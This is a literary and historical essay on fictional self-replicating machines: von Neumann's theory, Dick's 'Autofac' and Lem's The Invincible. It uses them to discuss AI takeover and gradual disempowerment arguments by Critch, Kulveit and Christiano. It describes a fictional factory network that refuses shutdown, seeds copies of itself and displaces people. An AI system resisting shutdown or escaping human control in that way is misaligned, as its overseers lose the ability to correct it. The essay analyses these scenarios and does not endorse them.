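# Mindless self-reproducing machines in fiction: "Autofac", The Invincible and the Berserkers

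## What it means for a machine to reproduce, and why intelligence may not be needed

A self-reproducing machine, or replicator, builds working copies of itself, each of which can build more. The idea is much older than the computer. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces it to the late 1600s, when scholars began to work out what would follow if animals were machines, as René Descartes held. The mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea its first proper theory in 1948. Over the next sixteen years, three science fiction writers published stories in which such machines overrun a world, and the machines never win by outthinking everyone else.

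The stories raise the question of whether machines must be cleverer than people to displace them. The best-known argument about machines leaving people behind, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, depends on superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The three writers imagined other ways for machines to displace people.

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955. In the story, a network of automatic factories called autofacs keeps supplying the survivors of a war. The survivors want to run their own affairs again, but nobody can cancel the order for the factories to produce.

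Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* came out as a serial in 1963 and as a book in 1964. In it, a spaceship crew lands on a planet where swarms of tiny machines have wiped out life on land. The machines evolved from abandoned automata by natural selection.

Fred Saberhagen's first Berserker story appeared in the magazine *If* in January 1963. The berserkers are automated warships left over from a war whose sides have both died out. They cross the galaxy destroying anything alive and building more of their kind.

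### Von Neumann's machine

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the printed version of his 1948 lecture, von Neumann pointed out that organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long stretches of evolution, more complicated. He also gave a common-sense reason to doubt that a machine could copy itself. If machine A can make machine B, then A has to contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to read and carry out that description. So A ought to be more complicated than B, and each generation ought to be simpler than the last.

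Von Neumann's solution borrowed from the logician Alan Turing, who had shown that one computing machine can do the work of any other if it is given a description of that machine. Von Neumann's machine also reads a description, but it builds another machine instead of writing marks on a tape. It sits in a reservoir where large numbers of elementary parts float, and he thought a dozen or so kinds of part would be enough.

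1. A constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it.
2. A copier, B, takes any description and duplicates it. Von Neumann compared it to a device that reads a punched tape and punches a second one just like it.
3. A controller, C, runs the other two in a fixed order. It has A build the machine in the description, has B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and turns it loose.
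4. Call the three together D, so that D = A + B + C. Without a description to work from, D makes nothing.
5. Write a description of D, call it I(D), and insert it into D. The result is E = D + I(D).

When E starts, A reads I(D) and builds a second D, B copies I(D), and C inserts the copy into the new D. The result is D + I(D), which is another E.

I(D) describes only D, and the machine copies that description into its offspring. E therefore doesn't need a description of the whole of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. The machine uses the same tape twice: the constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) puts the copying before the building, the reverse of von Neumann's order, but the order does not affect the result.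 The book also sets out a parallel with the living cell that biologists established only after von Neumann's work. Ribosomes do the constructor's job, the enzyme DNA polymerase does the copier's, and DNA is the description, which the cell both translates and duplicates.

None of this requires understanding. The constructor follows a list, the copier never interprets what it copies, and the controller repeats the same few operations every time. No part of E represents what E is for or what will happen when there are a million copies. Any ingenuity in the machine's design was in the description before the first copy was made, and each new machine inherits it through duplication of that description.

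The British geneticist Lionel Penrose made the same point with pieces of wood. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes his first model, from 1957. Blocks of two shapes lie loose in a channel too low for them to pass one another. Shaking the channel knocks them about but never links them. If a pair that is already hooked together is added, shaking makes the loose blocks hook up into more pairs in the same order as the first. A starting pair in the opposite order produces only pairs in that order.

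The theory establishes that copying takes no understanding, but it leaves open whether a machine with equally little understanding could mine ore, smelt it and repair itself in a real landscape. Much of the disagreement about mindless replicators is about that question. Penrose's blocks copy themselves because he cut them to do so, and von Neumann's machine finds its parts ready-made. The chemist Homer Jacobson, who got model railway cars to assemble copies of a two-car train in 1958, conceded that such models are simple assemblies of complex parts, whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple ones. Von Neumann's scheme also leaves out fuel and has no means of repair. His more abstract version, a pattern on a grid of squares, needed roughly 200,000 squares for one machine and its tape, and no working implementation appeared until 1995.

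### Moore's artificial plants

In *Artificial Living Plants*, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore (1956) proposed a self-reproducing machine that would get its materials from nature instead of taking parts from a stockroom, as von Neumann's did. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build von Neumann's version, since its only use was as a demonstration. Moore's machine would stand on a seashore, take magnesium and other elements from the water and silicon from the beach, and run on sunlight. It would make its own wires, gears and relays and assemble them into another machine like itself. People would harvest the machines for the materials they contained, much as they harvest cotton.

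These machines were attractive because their population would keep doubling, whereas an automatic factory turns out goods at a constant rate. If the population doubled every year, one machine would become 2³⁰ machines, more than a billion, in thirty years. Moore saw that without limits they "would soon fill up the oceans and the continents", and he suggested several precautions. The machines might migrate to set places for harvesting, and governments would need international controls over where they could grow. Each machine should copy the same blueprint exactly, at least at first, because a capacity to mutate might bring undesirable characteristics.

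Moore thought his machine would need little intelligence. He judged the remaining problems of logic no harder than those that designers of elevator controls and telephone exchanges solved regularly. Chemistry worried him more. He guessed that the whole design would take five to ten years and $50 million to $75 million if chemists could find a short list of materials with simple processes. If they could not, it might take decades and hundreds of millions. The low guess was far too hopeful. In 2020 Taylor and Dorin wrote that most work on physical machines of this kind was still at the stage of concepts and prototypes.

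Freitas and Merkle call Moore's article the first known suggestion of a real-world use for such machines. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse may have had the idea earlier. According to *From Idea to Reality*, his 1941 notebooks already contain thoughts about industrial plants that grow from a self-copying seed, but he published nothing on the subject until 1957.

Dick's factories appeared in print almost a year before Moore's plants. The reference entry *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013) suggests that von Neumann's theory may have influenced him. Freitas and Merkle think he had probably read it, since he wrote about von Neumann's game theory, but that is thin evidence. They also report a claim that Dick had finished the story by October 1954, six months before an article in *Scientific American* introduced the theory to a wide audience.

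### Reproducing, evolving, having a purpose, reasoning

Moore wanted a machine that would reproduce but not evolve. That goal is coherent because reproduction and evolution are different things, though discussions of replicators often confuse them with each other, and with having a purpose and being able to reason.

A machine reproduces if it makes working copies of itself. For the machines to evolve, the copies must sometimes differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. Von Neumann cared mainly about evolution. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts that he considered self-replication alone trivial, something that crystals do. A machine pursues a purpose if it acts to bring about a fixed result and corrects its course when something interferes. Reasoning here means working out what to do in a situation for which nobody supplied a procedure.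 Penrose's blocks reproduce without evolving, pursuing a purpose or reasoning, and a guided missile pursues a purpose without reproducing.

Here, a mindless machine is one that lacks general reasoning. It may still sense, react and pursue a fixed purpose, and it may or may not be conscious. The novelist George Eliot had already distinguished intelligence from consciousness in 1879. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, quotes her description of a planet full of machines that carry on something as intricate as human speech without awareness.

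| | Reproduces | Evolves | Pursues a purpose | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick's autofacs | Yes | No sign of it | Yes: to keep producing and delivering goods | Barely: the network works by set procedures |
| Lem's swarms | Yes | Yes | No: the units react, and nothing steers them towards a goal | No |
| Saberhagen's berserkers | Yes | Not by natural selection | Yes: to destroy all life | Yes |

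The berserkers plan, set traps and bargain with prisoners, so they are not mindless, and they aren't evidence of what mindless machines could do. But human beings can and do outwit them, so they are an example of thinking machines that dominate without superintelligence.

### Butler's argument and Good's

People were arguing about how machines might come to dominate humans long before anyone knew how to make a machine copy itself. Samuel Butler was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he sent *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius".

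Butler argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. People keep and refine the types that serve them, and the rest die out, as he expected clocks might one day give way to watches. As they are refined, machines gain more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". Meanwhile, more and more people spend their working lives tending them. The machines in the letter gain supremacy without scheming or even wanting anything, as people adopt one welcome convenience after another. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if his readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

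It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. Commentators still disagree over whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him, and in 1865 he wrote a second letter that treats machines as extensions of the human body rather than rivals to it.

Taken at face value, Butler's argument has a flaw that he partly recognised. His machines cannot reproduce without people. He wrote that this would always be so, then a few lines later that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs. Until they do, he admitted, they would be at least as badly off without humanity as humanity would be without its animals. Such machines can make their owners dependent on them but can hardly replace them, and the owners still choose which types survive. Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, removed this flaw in theory in about 1867. In a talk to a Cambridge discussion club, he imagined a machine that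 makes others like itself with slight variations, so that those best at finding their own fuel stay active longest. He observed that natural selection involves "only purely mechanical agencies". The talk was not published until 1994. Von Neumann's design explained how the copying could work, which neither Butler nor Marshall had done.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (quoted in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intellect far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention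 people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often drop. Good favoured building one, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

Good described one way machines could overtake humans, but his reasoning doesn't show that it is the only way. His argument doesn't cover a machine that only copies itself and designs nothing. In his remark about self-acting power, Butler denies that only a greater intellect could take away the advantage that intellect gave humans over other animals. That idea could otherwise be used to extend Good's argument to machines that only copy themselves.

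### Where the answers part

In Dick's story, the machines need only a standing order, provided nobody can cancel it and they can repair and extend themselves. Lem emphasizes natural selection, which requires neither an order nor a designer. Saberhagen's machines combine a fixed hostile purpose and ordinary cunning with firepower and persistence. The opposing view is that people can contain any replicator that lacks a superior mind by studying it, finding out what it depends on and cutting that off, because it will not think of a response.

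The case for containment is strong if the machines always need something that only people make, so Dick and Lem both have to assume that they don't. Lem's machines also become dangerous only if their copies vary in ways that selection can use. For Dick, the main question is whether anyone can still stop the machines once the people who gave the order are gone. Saberhagen and the defenders of containment disagree mainly about whether people can learn an enemy's weaknesses faster than it can kill them and build more of itself.

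## Dick's "Autofac": an order that nobody can cancel is enough

The survivors in "Autofac" live at the mercy of machines that their own side built to feed them. The machines have no malice and can barely think. But the network controls almost all the industry that is left, repairs whatever people break, and has orders to keep supplying them until a condition is met that its own operation prevents. Dick's position, at its strongest, is that this is enough to dominate people. They can't walk away from their only source of tools and medicine, their attacks do little lasting damage, and the network's instructions don't count their requests as a reason to stop.

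None of this requires the machines to copy themselves. They do that only in the last few pages, after years of running people's lives. Unlike Butler's machines, Dick's factories mine their own ore, make their own spare parts, and need nothing from the people they supply.

### Smashed goods and "pizzled" milk

The story, which Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* page carries in full, opens on a road outside a settlement near Kansas City. Five years earlier, at the start of a world war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics set the network to work across the planet and gave it priority over people for raw materials. The war is now over, but it destroyed the knowledge of how to give the network new instructions.

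Three men are waiting for the delivery truck. Perine and Morrison live nearby. O'Neill comes from the Chicago region, where he once short-circuited the local factory's fence long enough to steal some data tapes. The factory then put up a better fence. He has brought a written list of things to try, so that they don't keep repeating themselves. He thinks the problem is communication. In his view, a few signals out of a billion must mean something to the machines, and people have to rediscover them.

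The men smash the whole delivery in front of the truck. The truck radios its factory and tips out an identical load. The men then put the new load back on board. The truck pauses, buzzes and dumps it again, and from then on it unloads as fast as they can reload.

Both attempts fail because the truck's job is to leave goods with the settlement, and the delivery is incomplete if the goods are broken or still on the truck. The men want to refuse the delivery, but the truck has no procedure for a refusal, only for a failed delivery. Smashing the goods makes matters worse, since each replacement uses up more of the materials the men want to save.

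In the third attempt, the men pretend that the milk is bad. They drink from a tank, spit the milk out in disgust and kick the tank over, then open a second tank and complain about that too. The truck drops a form with a list of boxes for the nature of the defect. O'Neill sees that if they mark any of them, the factory will test the milk, find nothing wrong and ignore the complaint. So he has Morrison write in the blank space at the bottom that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a word he has just made up. The truck leaves a reply saying that the factory will send a representative.

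A system that works from fixed categories has gaps between them, and the men find one in an afternoon by trying things. That should encourage anyone who thinks people can contain mindless machines, but it helps the men only a little, because the network has a set procedure of collecting more data when a complaint fits none of its categories.

### The representative and the shutdown rule

The representative is an upright machine shaped roughly like a person. It introduces itself with a recording of a long-dead technician, who warns listeners not to treat it as human: "Although purposeful, it is not capable of conceptual thought". It can only rearrange material it already has, which makes it mindless in almost the sense used here.

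O'Neill wants to move the conversation from milk to closing the network. Asked what "pizzled" means, he says that it describes a product made when nobody needs it. The representative replies that its analysis shows a need for milk in the area, that its original tapes list milk as essential to the human diet, and that there is no other source. O'Neill says that people would rather go without until they can find some cows. The representative answers that this contradicts the tapes and that there are no cows. When Morrison says that people will make synthetic milk themselves, it replies that the network will keep supplying them until they find another source. Perine shouts after it that they can't, because the network has all the equipment.

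The machine has no strategy in its conversation with O'Neill. It came to ask about milk and returns to milk every time. Dick writes that it is outwitting O'Neill, but a few lines later he credits its victory to a "one-track mind", which fits much better. Single words in this story are weak evidence, though, because they may not be Dick's. According to Philip K. Dick Fans, the editor of *Galaxy*, Horace Gold, habitually altered the stories he bought, and his changes to this one annoyed Dick so much that Dick refused to sell Gold more unless the practice stopped. A more intelligent machine might have been easier to deal with, because it could have grasped that people wanted to run their own affairs and asked whether its instructions still made sense. This one cannot consider that question, so no argument O'Neill makes can persuade it.

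Finally O'Neill drops the pretense and tells the machine that the war is over and that people want it to shut down. The machine replies that shutdown is "not geared to begin until network production merely duplicates outside production". Its sampling finds no outside production, so the network carries on.

The rule is circular in practice. The network will stop once people produce for themselves what it now produces for them, but to do that they need machines and raw materials. The network holds the machines and is using up the raw materials, and it will release neither while it is running. Outside production therefore stays at zero, so each new sample shows that people still need supplying, and the network keeps running.

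The Institute's engineers had a sensible reason for writing this rule. Anyone who designs a supply system for a country under bombardment will worry about cutting people off too early, and the rule prevents that by ending supplies only when something else has replaced them. The engineers' mistake was to assume that outside production would recover by itself while the network monitored it. They also had the network measure only what people currently produce, not what they could produce if they had the equipment, what they want, or whether there is still a war. O'Neill began the day believing that the problem was one of communication. By the end of this conversation he has communicated the news, but the factories aren't designed to stop in response to it.

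In hindsight, the Institute could have given the network a better rule. It could have designed the network to stop on a fixed date unless someone renewed the order, to hand over one dairy plant and see whether people could run it, or to accept a stop order from the settlements. Each option would have been risky in wartime. People might have starved if the war had outlasted the fixed date, and an enemy might have sent the stop order. Dick doesn't say why the Institute chose as it did, but such worries would explain it, and real designers with the same worries would be tempted to do the same.

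In principle, people could also get round the rule by producing things without the network's equipment. O'Neill and Morrison later fly over some people who are trying this. They live in the ruins of their old town, beyond the reach of any factory, with a few acres of drooping vegetables, some chickens and a horse. The representative seems to overlook them when it claims that there is no outside production, perhaps because the network doesn't sample places it doesn't serve. They are close to starvation. Morrison thinks it is their own fault for not joining a settlement. O'Neill thinks they are attempting what everyone wants to do, but that it won't work without machines.

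### Violence, and a heap of tungsten

Morrison responds to the shutdown rule by hitting the representative with a steel pipe. The others in the room join in and drag the machine to the floor. Small repair units roll in, move between people's legs, gather up the wreckage, including the torn fragments, and leave. A second representative, identical to the first, comes through the door, and two more stand in the hall.

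The violence is useless because the representative only collects data and isn't in charge of anything. The network has plenty of others, and when one is wrecked, the repair team recovers most of the metal. O'Neill thinks such attacks are worse than useless because they lead the network to build more defences, as his raid on the Chicago factory did.

The second representative objects to the damage because raw materials are running dangerously low and people need what is left for consumer goods. This slip is more useful to the men than anything they got by arguing. O'Neill starts to wonder what the network is shortest of and what it would fight for.

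He had already explained to the others how the network divides up its territory. Perine had asked nervously whether the designers had set any limit on growth. They had confined each factory to its own area, but "the network itself is unbounded". Nothing limits how much the factories may dig in total, so although each one stays within its boundary, together they have used up half a dozen basic minerals and are still searching. The designers appear to have set the boundaries to keep factories out of each other's way.

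The boundaries work well. From a helicopter, O'Neill and Morrison watch one factory's search party roll past a line of ore carts belonging to another, and neither reacts. O'Neill reasons that two neighbouring factories might react to each other if both ran out of the same thing. The settlements pool their back-order slips, which list goods the factories have failed to deliver, and work out which materials each factory lacks. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, so people strip it from cutting tools, electrical switches, magnets and surgical instruments, and pile it up at a spot equally far from both.

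The plan almost fails. Pittsburgh's search machines find the heap first, and its carts have removed nearly all of it when a machine from Detroit arrives and rams the leading cart. Both factories send for reinforcements. The carts soon carry guns, and factory representatives arrive to fire them. Each side recruits other factories as allies. The Kansas City factory notifies the settlement that it has suspended all shipments.

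This is the only attempt that does real damage to the network, and it works because the factories can't reason. People worked out from a list of late deliveries what would make two factories fight, but the factories couldn't work out that somebody had put a heap of surgical instruments in a wasteland. The plan still doesn't give anyone control of the network. O'Neill realises on the first night that it is too late for people to change their minds. They can't stop the war they have started between the machines, just as they couldn't cancel the deliveries.

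The war also makes it somewhat harder to believe that these machines can't think. Atlanta sends boring machines underground to destroy Kansas City's deep levels. San Francisco sends flying bombs across half a continent, and O'Neill's wife Judith says some of the factories' bombs were better than anything in the human war. The last bomb ignores a crippled ore cart until the Kansas City factory opens its doors for the cart, then follows it inside and explodes. That is a lot to expect from a system that can only rearrange material it already has. Perhaps the factories have a narrow talent for engineering and no general reasoning, much as a chess program can beat a grandmaster and do nothing else. Or perhaps Dick just wanted an exciting war. The first half of the story supports his position better, because the machines there only have to deliver goods, make repairs and send another representative.

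### What the survivors win

Thirteen months later the network is almost silent. O'Neill, Judith and Perine sit on a pile of broken concrete and watch the last flying bomb gut the Kansas City factory. They appear to have won, and O'Neill asks whether this was what they wanted.

Their settlement has decayed badly. People grow ragged wheat, hammer out their own tools, travel by horse and cart, and send messages by telegraph. They have converted a few trucks to burn wood. Still, the settlements trade with one another, and their clothes are coarse but sturdy. This is the kind of outside production that the shutdown rule required, but it began after the deliveries stopped and comes nowhere near duplicating what the factories used to make. Perine hopes to set up assembly lines in the captured factories, but the machinery they find has melted into slag, and they have no hoists to lift out the rest.

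Deep inside the ruin, Morrison feels a vibration through the floor. He and O'Neill burn a hole in it with a blowtorch and, for a second, see a brightly lit assembly line running. It stops. A machine climbs the wall and welds a plate over the hole, and the vibration starts again. The men trace the line's output to a nozzle hidden among rocks a quarter of a mile away, which is firing small cylinders into the sky, each at a slightly different angle. One has smashed against the mountainside. Metal specks smaller than ants are crawling out of it and have begun to build something. The specks from a cylinder that landed earlier have built enough for O'Neill to recognise a miniature copy of the factory.

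O'Neill says they are back where they started, and he doesn't know whether that is good or bad. Morrison supposes the seeds are already landing all over the Earth. O'Neill then thinks that some of them might be fast enough to leave the planet.

The seeds make the network much harder to destroy. Before them, someone with enough explosives could in principle have destroyed every factory, and the factories very nearly destroyed one another. Because a dying factory scatters seeds, the network can now survive the loss of every large installation, and people would have to find thousands of tiny factories before they grew. The scattering may also end the old territories. Each original factory had an assigned area, but the nozzle sends out seeds at random, and nothing in the story indicates that the new factories will have boundaries.

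### A survival instinct, or just the order

In a 1976 note about the story, which Philip K. Dick Fans reproduces, Dick wrote that fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things and perhaps arrive at similar solutions. The seeds are clearly one of those solutions, because a factory that can't defend itself can still scatter its offspring, as plants do.

The story works without any such instinct, though. A factory ordered to keep supplying people can't do so if it no longer exists. Repairing itself, defending its ore carts and planting a successor all help it carry out the order, and engineers who expected their factories to be bombed had good reason to build in these abilities. O'Neill takes the buried assembly line to be one such provision, a section set to keep running after the rest has gone. This reading is less eerie than Dick's but in one respect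 more worrying, because the machines don't have to develop anything new to act this way. Any order that has no workable way to end gives a machine that can protect itself a reason to keep doing so.

In *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not*, a student essay on Dick and von Neumann, Srinivasan (2001) goes further and argues that the network has evolved its ability to reproduce and that the seeds will grow into improved factories. The story doesn't support this, since O'Neill sees a small replica of the old factory and nothing suggests that the copies vary. Srinivasan is more persuasive on the story's moral, contrasting Dick's ruined landscape with von Neumann's enthusiasm for the arms race and pointing out that there are no children in the story, where only the factories reproduce successfully among the settlements.

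In the same note, Dick reports that the science fiction writer Thomas Disch called the story one of the genre's earliest ecological warnings. Disch reprinted it in 1971 in *The Ruins of Earth*, an anthology that Open Library describes as sixteen stories on themes of ecological catastrophe. The text amply supports this reading, since the factories strip the planet of minerals to make goods that people are begging them not to make. The critic Hazel Pierce, in a passage that Philip K. Dick Fans also quotes, connects this with planned obsolescence and with buying habits that advertisers instil. Both readings treat the network as a caricature of an economy that produces for the sake of producing.

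Bombs did most of the damage to Dick's landscape, which weakens the ecological reading. The craters, the slag and the mutant rats all come from the human war. Depletion is still a real threat, and the survivors fear it more than anything else the network does. But they also badly miss what the factories provided once the factories are gone, which makes "Autofac" more divided than a simple warning against industry.

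### Whether it takes a war

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a similar warning outside fiction. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. Its owner could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

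Wiener was thinking mainly of machines that may act so fast that people don't have the information to step in until the machine has finished. Dick's survivors have years to step in and know exactly what is going wrong, but they lack the authority to give an order that the network will accept. Wiener's bottle maker loses his money, but he can still walk into his factory and turn it off.

The obvious objection to Dick's story is that he needed a world war to take away people's power to cancel the order. O'Neill says that the Institute once had complete control over the network. If one of its engineers had survived with the right tapes, the survivors would not have needed to get the factory's attention with a nonsense complaint about "pizzled" milk. Real operators have manuals, backups and colleagues who know the system, and it takes an extraordinary disaster to destroy all of them while leaving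 the machines in working order.

The objection is right about cancelling the order, but it has less force against the survivors' other problem, their dependence on the network. If an engineer turned up in the fifth year and switched everything off, the settlements would face much the same shortages as they do after the machines' war. They would be in a far better position, with working factories instead of craters, but they would have to learn to run them before their supplies gave out. With a stop code, people could cancel the order, but doing so would be painful. For them to escape comfortably, the network would also have to hand over its equipment gradually, which the shutdown rule doesn't provide for.

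Competition could create the same kind of dependence in peacetime that war creates in Dick's story, even if nobody lost the instructions. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes one way this could happen. Competing companies hand more and more of their management and production to AI systems, and the most automated companies win. These companies come to trade mainly with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web", and their work becomes too fast and complicated for people to tell whether they still benefit from it. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No machine in the web is in charge, and closing one company only leaves its business to the others.

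*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. It argues that these institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems fill those roles, the institutions lose a strong reason to serve people, and the remaining formal controls, such as votes, may weaken too. "Autofac" illustrates this better than it illustrates the risk of a lost password. When the men smash their deliveries and send them back, they are trying a consumer boycott, but the autofacs don't depend on sales.

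Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied to Critch that such an outcome still depends on the systems failing the people they work for. Unlike the representative in Dick's story, AI systems capable of running an economy could advise people about where it was heading, and if they were loyal to their owners, they would warn them and help prevent the harm. This is a good reply, and it also applies to much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It narrows the danger to two cases: systems that are not really loyal, and owners who hear the warning but can't agree to act on it because whoever slows down first will lose.

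The second case isn't far-fetched, since fishing fleets have emptied seas while their captains knew it was happening. But it differs from Dick's story in two ways. His survivors all want the network off from the start, and none of them profits from keeping it on, yet they can't stop it. In a production web, many people could still stop some part of it, but at every step some of them would be making money from letting it run.

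## Lem's The Invincible: natural selection among machines is enough

The machines on Regis III, the desert planet in Lem's novel, descend from robots whose owners died millions of years ago. Unlike Dick's factories, which carry out an order somebody once gave them, they have no order left to follow. They behave as they do because machines that behaved that way left more copies. Lem calls this necroevolution, or evolution by natural selection among non-living machines.

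Lem holds that selection alone can give machines control of a world without making them clever. Intelligence helps only if its benefits outweigh the energy and material needed to build and run a better brain. Suppose two types share the same supply of energy, and the cleverer type takes three times as much to make. It will spread only if it is more than three times as likely to last long enough to copy itself. If 40 per cent of the simple machines last that long, the clever ones would need a survival rate of more than 120 per cent, which is impossible.

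Intelligence can be an advantage if it brings in more energy than it uses, as it did for people through farming and mining. So the argument works best where intelligence can gain little extra energy. Regis III comes close, since its machines run on sunlight, though a clever enough machine could presumably build bigger collectors or shade its rivals.

### Dr Lauda's hypothesis

The 83 crew members of the cruiser Invincible come to Regis III to find out why her sister ship, the Condor, stopped answering. They find animals in the sea, nothing alive on land, and masses of ruined metal that look like cities. Dr Lauda, one of the ship's scientists, works out a history that would explain all this.

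He supposes that a ship from another civilisation landed there millions of years ago. According to *Cztery katastrofy i dwie ewolucje* (Kukulak, 2018), a study of the book's place in Lem's work, the visitors came from the star zeta Lyrae, which the novel places sixteen light years away. The visitors died, but their automata kept working and could make more of themselves. The automata competed with one another and with the planet's land animals, which died out.

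In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, her foreword to the novel, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles (2020) traces the outcome of this struggle to solar power. Smaller machines need less energy, so selection favoured smaller and smaller ones. Geometry supports this, since a machine half as long in every direction has a quarter of the surface to catch sunlight but only an eighth of the material to keep running, so each gram gets twice as much light.

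Two kinds of machine survived. One stays in place and looks like metal bushes. The other consists of tiny flying machines, which the crew compares to flies. Larger machines that couldn't move lost the contest, and the supposed cities are their remains. Kukulak adds that a cooling climate destroyed the last of them, while the black swarms survived.

Hayles points out that Lem only minimally explains how the automata reproduce. Lem postulates that they can manufacture themselves with modifications, but doesn't explain how a machine the size of an insect would mine metal, refine it and shape it into another machine.

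Kukulak notices that Regis III has had two native faunas, one of flesh and one of metal, and that each went through a natural disaster that spared its smaller members. A nearby supernova killed the great reptiles but not the smaller animals, and the cold killed the iron "cities" but not the swarms. Visitors also threatened both faunas, since the arrival of the aliens from Lyra doomed the land animals and the humans consider wiping out the machines. Kukulak suspects that Lem built this pattern to illustrate an idea from his later essays, that life needs a certain sequence of catastrophes to arise. If so, the history of Regis III is weak evidence that selection tends to favour small, simple machines, because Lem chose the disasters.

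### How the cloud works

Alone or in small groups, the flies are harmless and can do only very simple things. When threatened, they gather into huge, fast-moving clouds that can climb to the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Together they generate electromagnetic fields strong enough to erase the memory of anyone inside the cloud. The victims survive the attack itself, but it leaves them as helpless as infants.

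No fly directs the others, and the cloud as a whole has no plan for getting rid of the ship. It only reacts to what is near it.

Hayles compares the cloud with computer simulations of flocks and shoals, in which each animal follows rules that fit in a few lines of code and responds only to the four or five animals nearest to it. When a predator approaches a school of fish, the fish closest to it turns first and its neighbours follow, so the whole school swerves although no fish sees the whole scene. These simulations make it believable that very simple machines could form a cloud and steer it. They do less to explain the weapon, because an enormous number of tiny generators would have to keep their fields in step, and fields that are out of step largely cancel.

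### The Condor, the Cyclops and Rohan's walk

The Condor's crew met the cloud first and forgot how to feed themselves. The search party finds the men dead on an intact ship with plenty of food, and tooth marks in bars of soap.

The cloud then catches some of the Invincible's own people, and Horpach, the commander, responds with heavier and heavier weapons. The strongest machine he can send out is the Cyclops, an unmanned vehicle with a force field and an antimatter weapon. It destroys enormous numbers of flies, but more keep arriving, and the cloud eventually disables the Cyclops's electronic brain. The vehicle heads back towards the ship, out of control, and the crew has to destroy it.

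The Cyclops is the novel's clearest case of intelligence as a handicap. It depends on a central brain with a memory, so a field that scrambles memories can make it dangerous to its owners, whereas the flies have almost no memory to scramble.

Superior firepower usually defeats an enemy by destroying something it needs, such as a headquarters, a supply line or the will to go on. An army may retreat after losing a tenth of its soldiers, but a cloud that loses a tenth of its flies behaves exactly as before. The flies can't be frightened, and none of them can surrender for the rest. The losses in each exchange are also unequal, because the flies are interchangeable, while the crew regards each of its members as irreplaceable.

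Fans have objected on TV Tropes' *The Invincible* page that the flies are too tough, because machines so small could neither shield their electronics nor survive the heat of nuclear and antimatter explosions. Small size helps a machine catch more sunlight per gram, but by the same geometry it also catches more heat per gram from a bomb. Lem could have conceded that every fly near an explosion dies, because the swarm needs only enough survivors elsewhere to fill the gap.

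But weapons could eventually wipe out a swarm if they destroyed flies faster than the survivors could build new ones. The crew concludes that this would take destruction on the scale of the whole planet, which is more than one ship can manage and more than the planet is worth to them.

Four men are still missing, almost certainly dead. Horpach lets Rohan, his second-in-command, decide whether to risk another life to make sure. Rohan goes himself, wearing a device that hides his brain activity. He walks calmly through canyons full of metal flies and bushes and does nothing threatening. He finds some of the men dead and comes back unharmed. The ship will leave, and Rohan means to ask that people leave the planet's machines alone.

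Rohan gets through because he knows what the cloud reacts to. An intelligent enemy might have wondered what a lone man was doing in its territory. The cloud has no mind, so he can slip past it without raising suspicion, even though he couldn't have frightened it away.

### The ability to stop

Hayles reads the search for the four men as a contest between two sets of values. The search makes sense only if human life is precious, if the crew needs to believe that its commander will do everything possible to save them, and if each person is unique. None of this applies to the flies, for which only the swarm matters. She relates the difference to the burdens of human intelligence, which include a long childhood, heavy investment in each individual, and dependence on partners and a community. On another planet with another history, the benefits of such intelligence might not outweigh these burdens.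 She takes Rohan's conclusion that "not everything everywhere is for us" as Lem's own challenge to the habit of putting humans at the centre.

The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who wrote an extensive commentary on Lem's collected works, argues in his afterword to the novel that the same events show a human advantage, the ability to stop. People can't annihilate the swarm, but unlike the swarm, they can overcome the instinct to keep fighting for the upper hand. Similarly, the *The Invincible* page on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, observes that machines, including those made by humans, fight by reflex until they destroy themselves, and that only reasoning beings can free themselves from this. That description of machines fits both the Cyclops and the flies.

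The crew survives because it is able to stop fighting, but the flies keep control of Regis III. Stopping is also easy to recommend to people who can go home, and it would not have saved the animals that lived on the planet before the machines.

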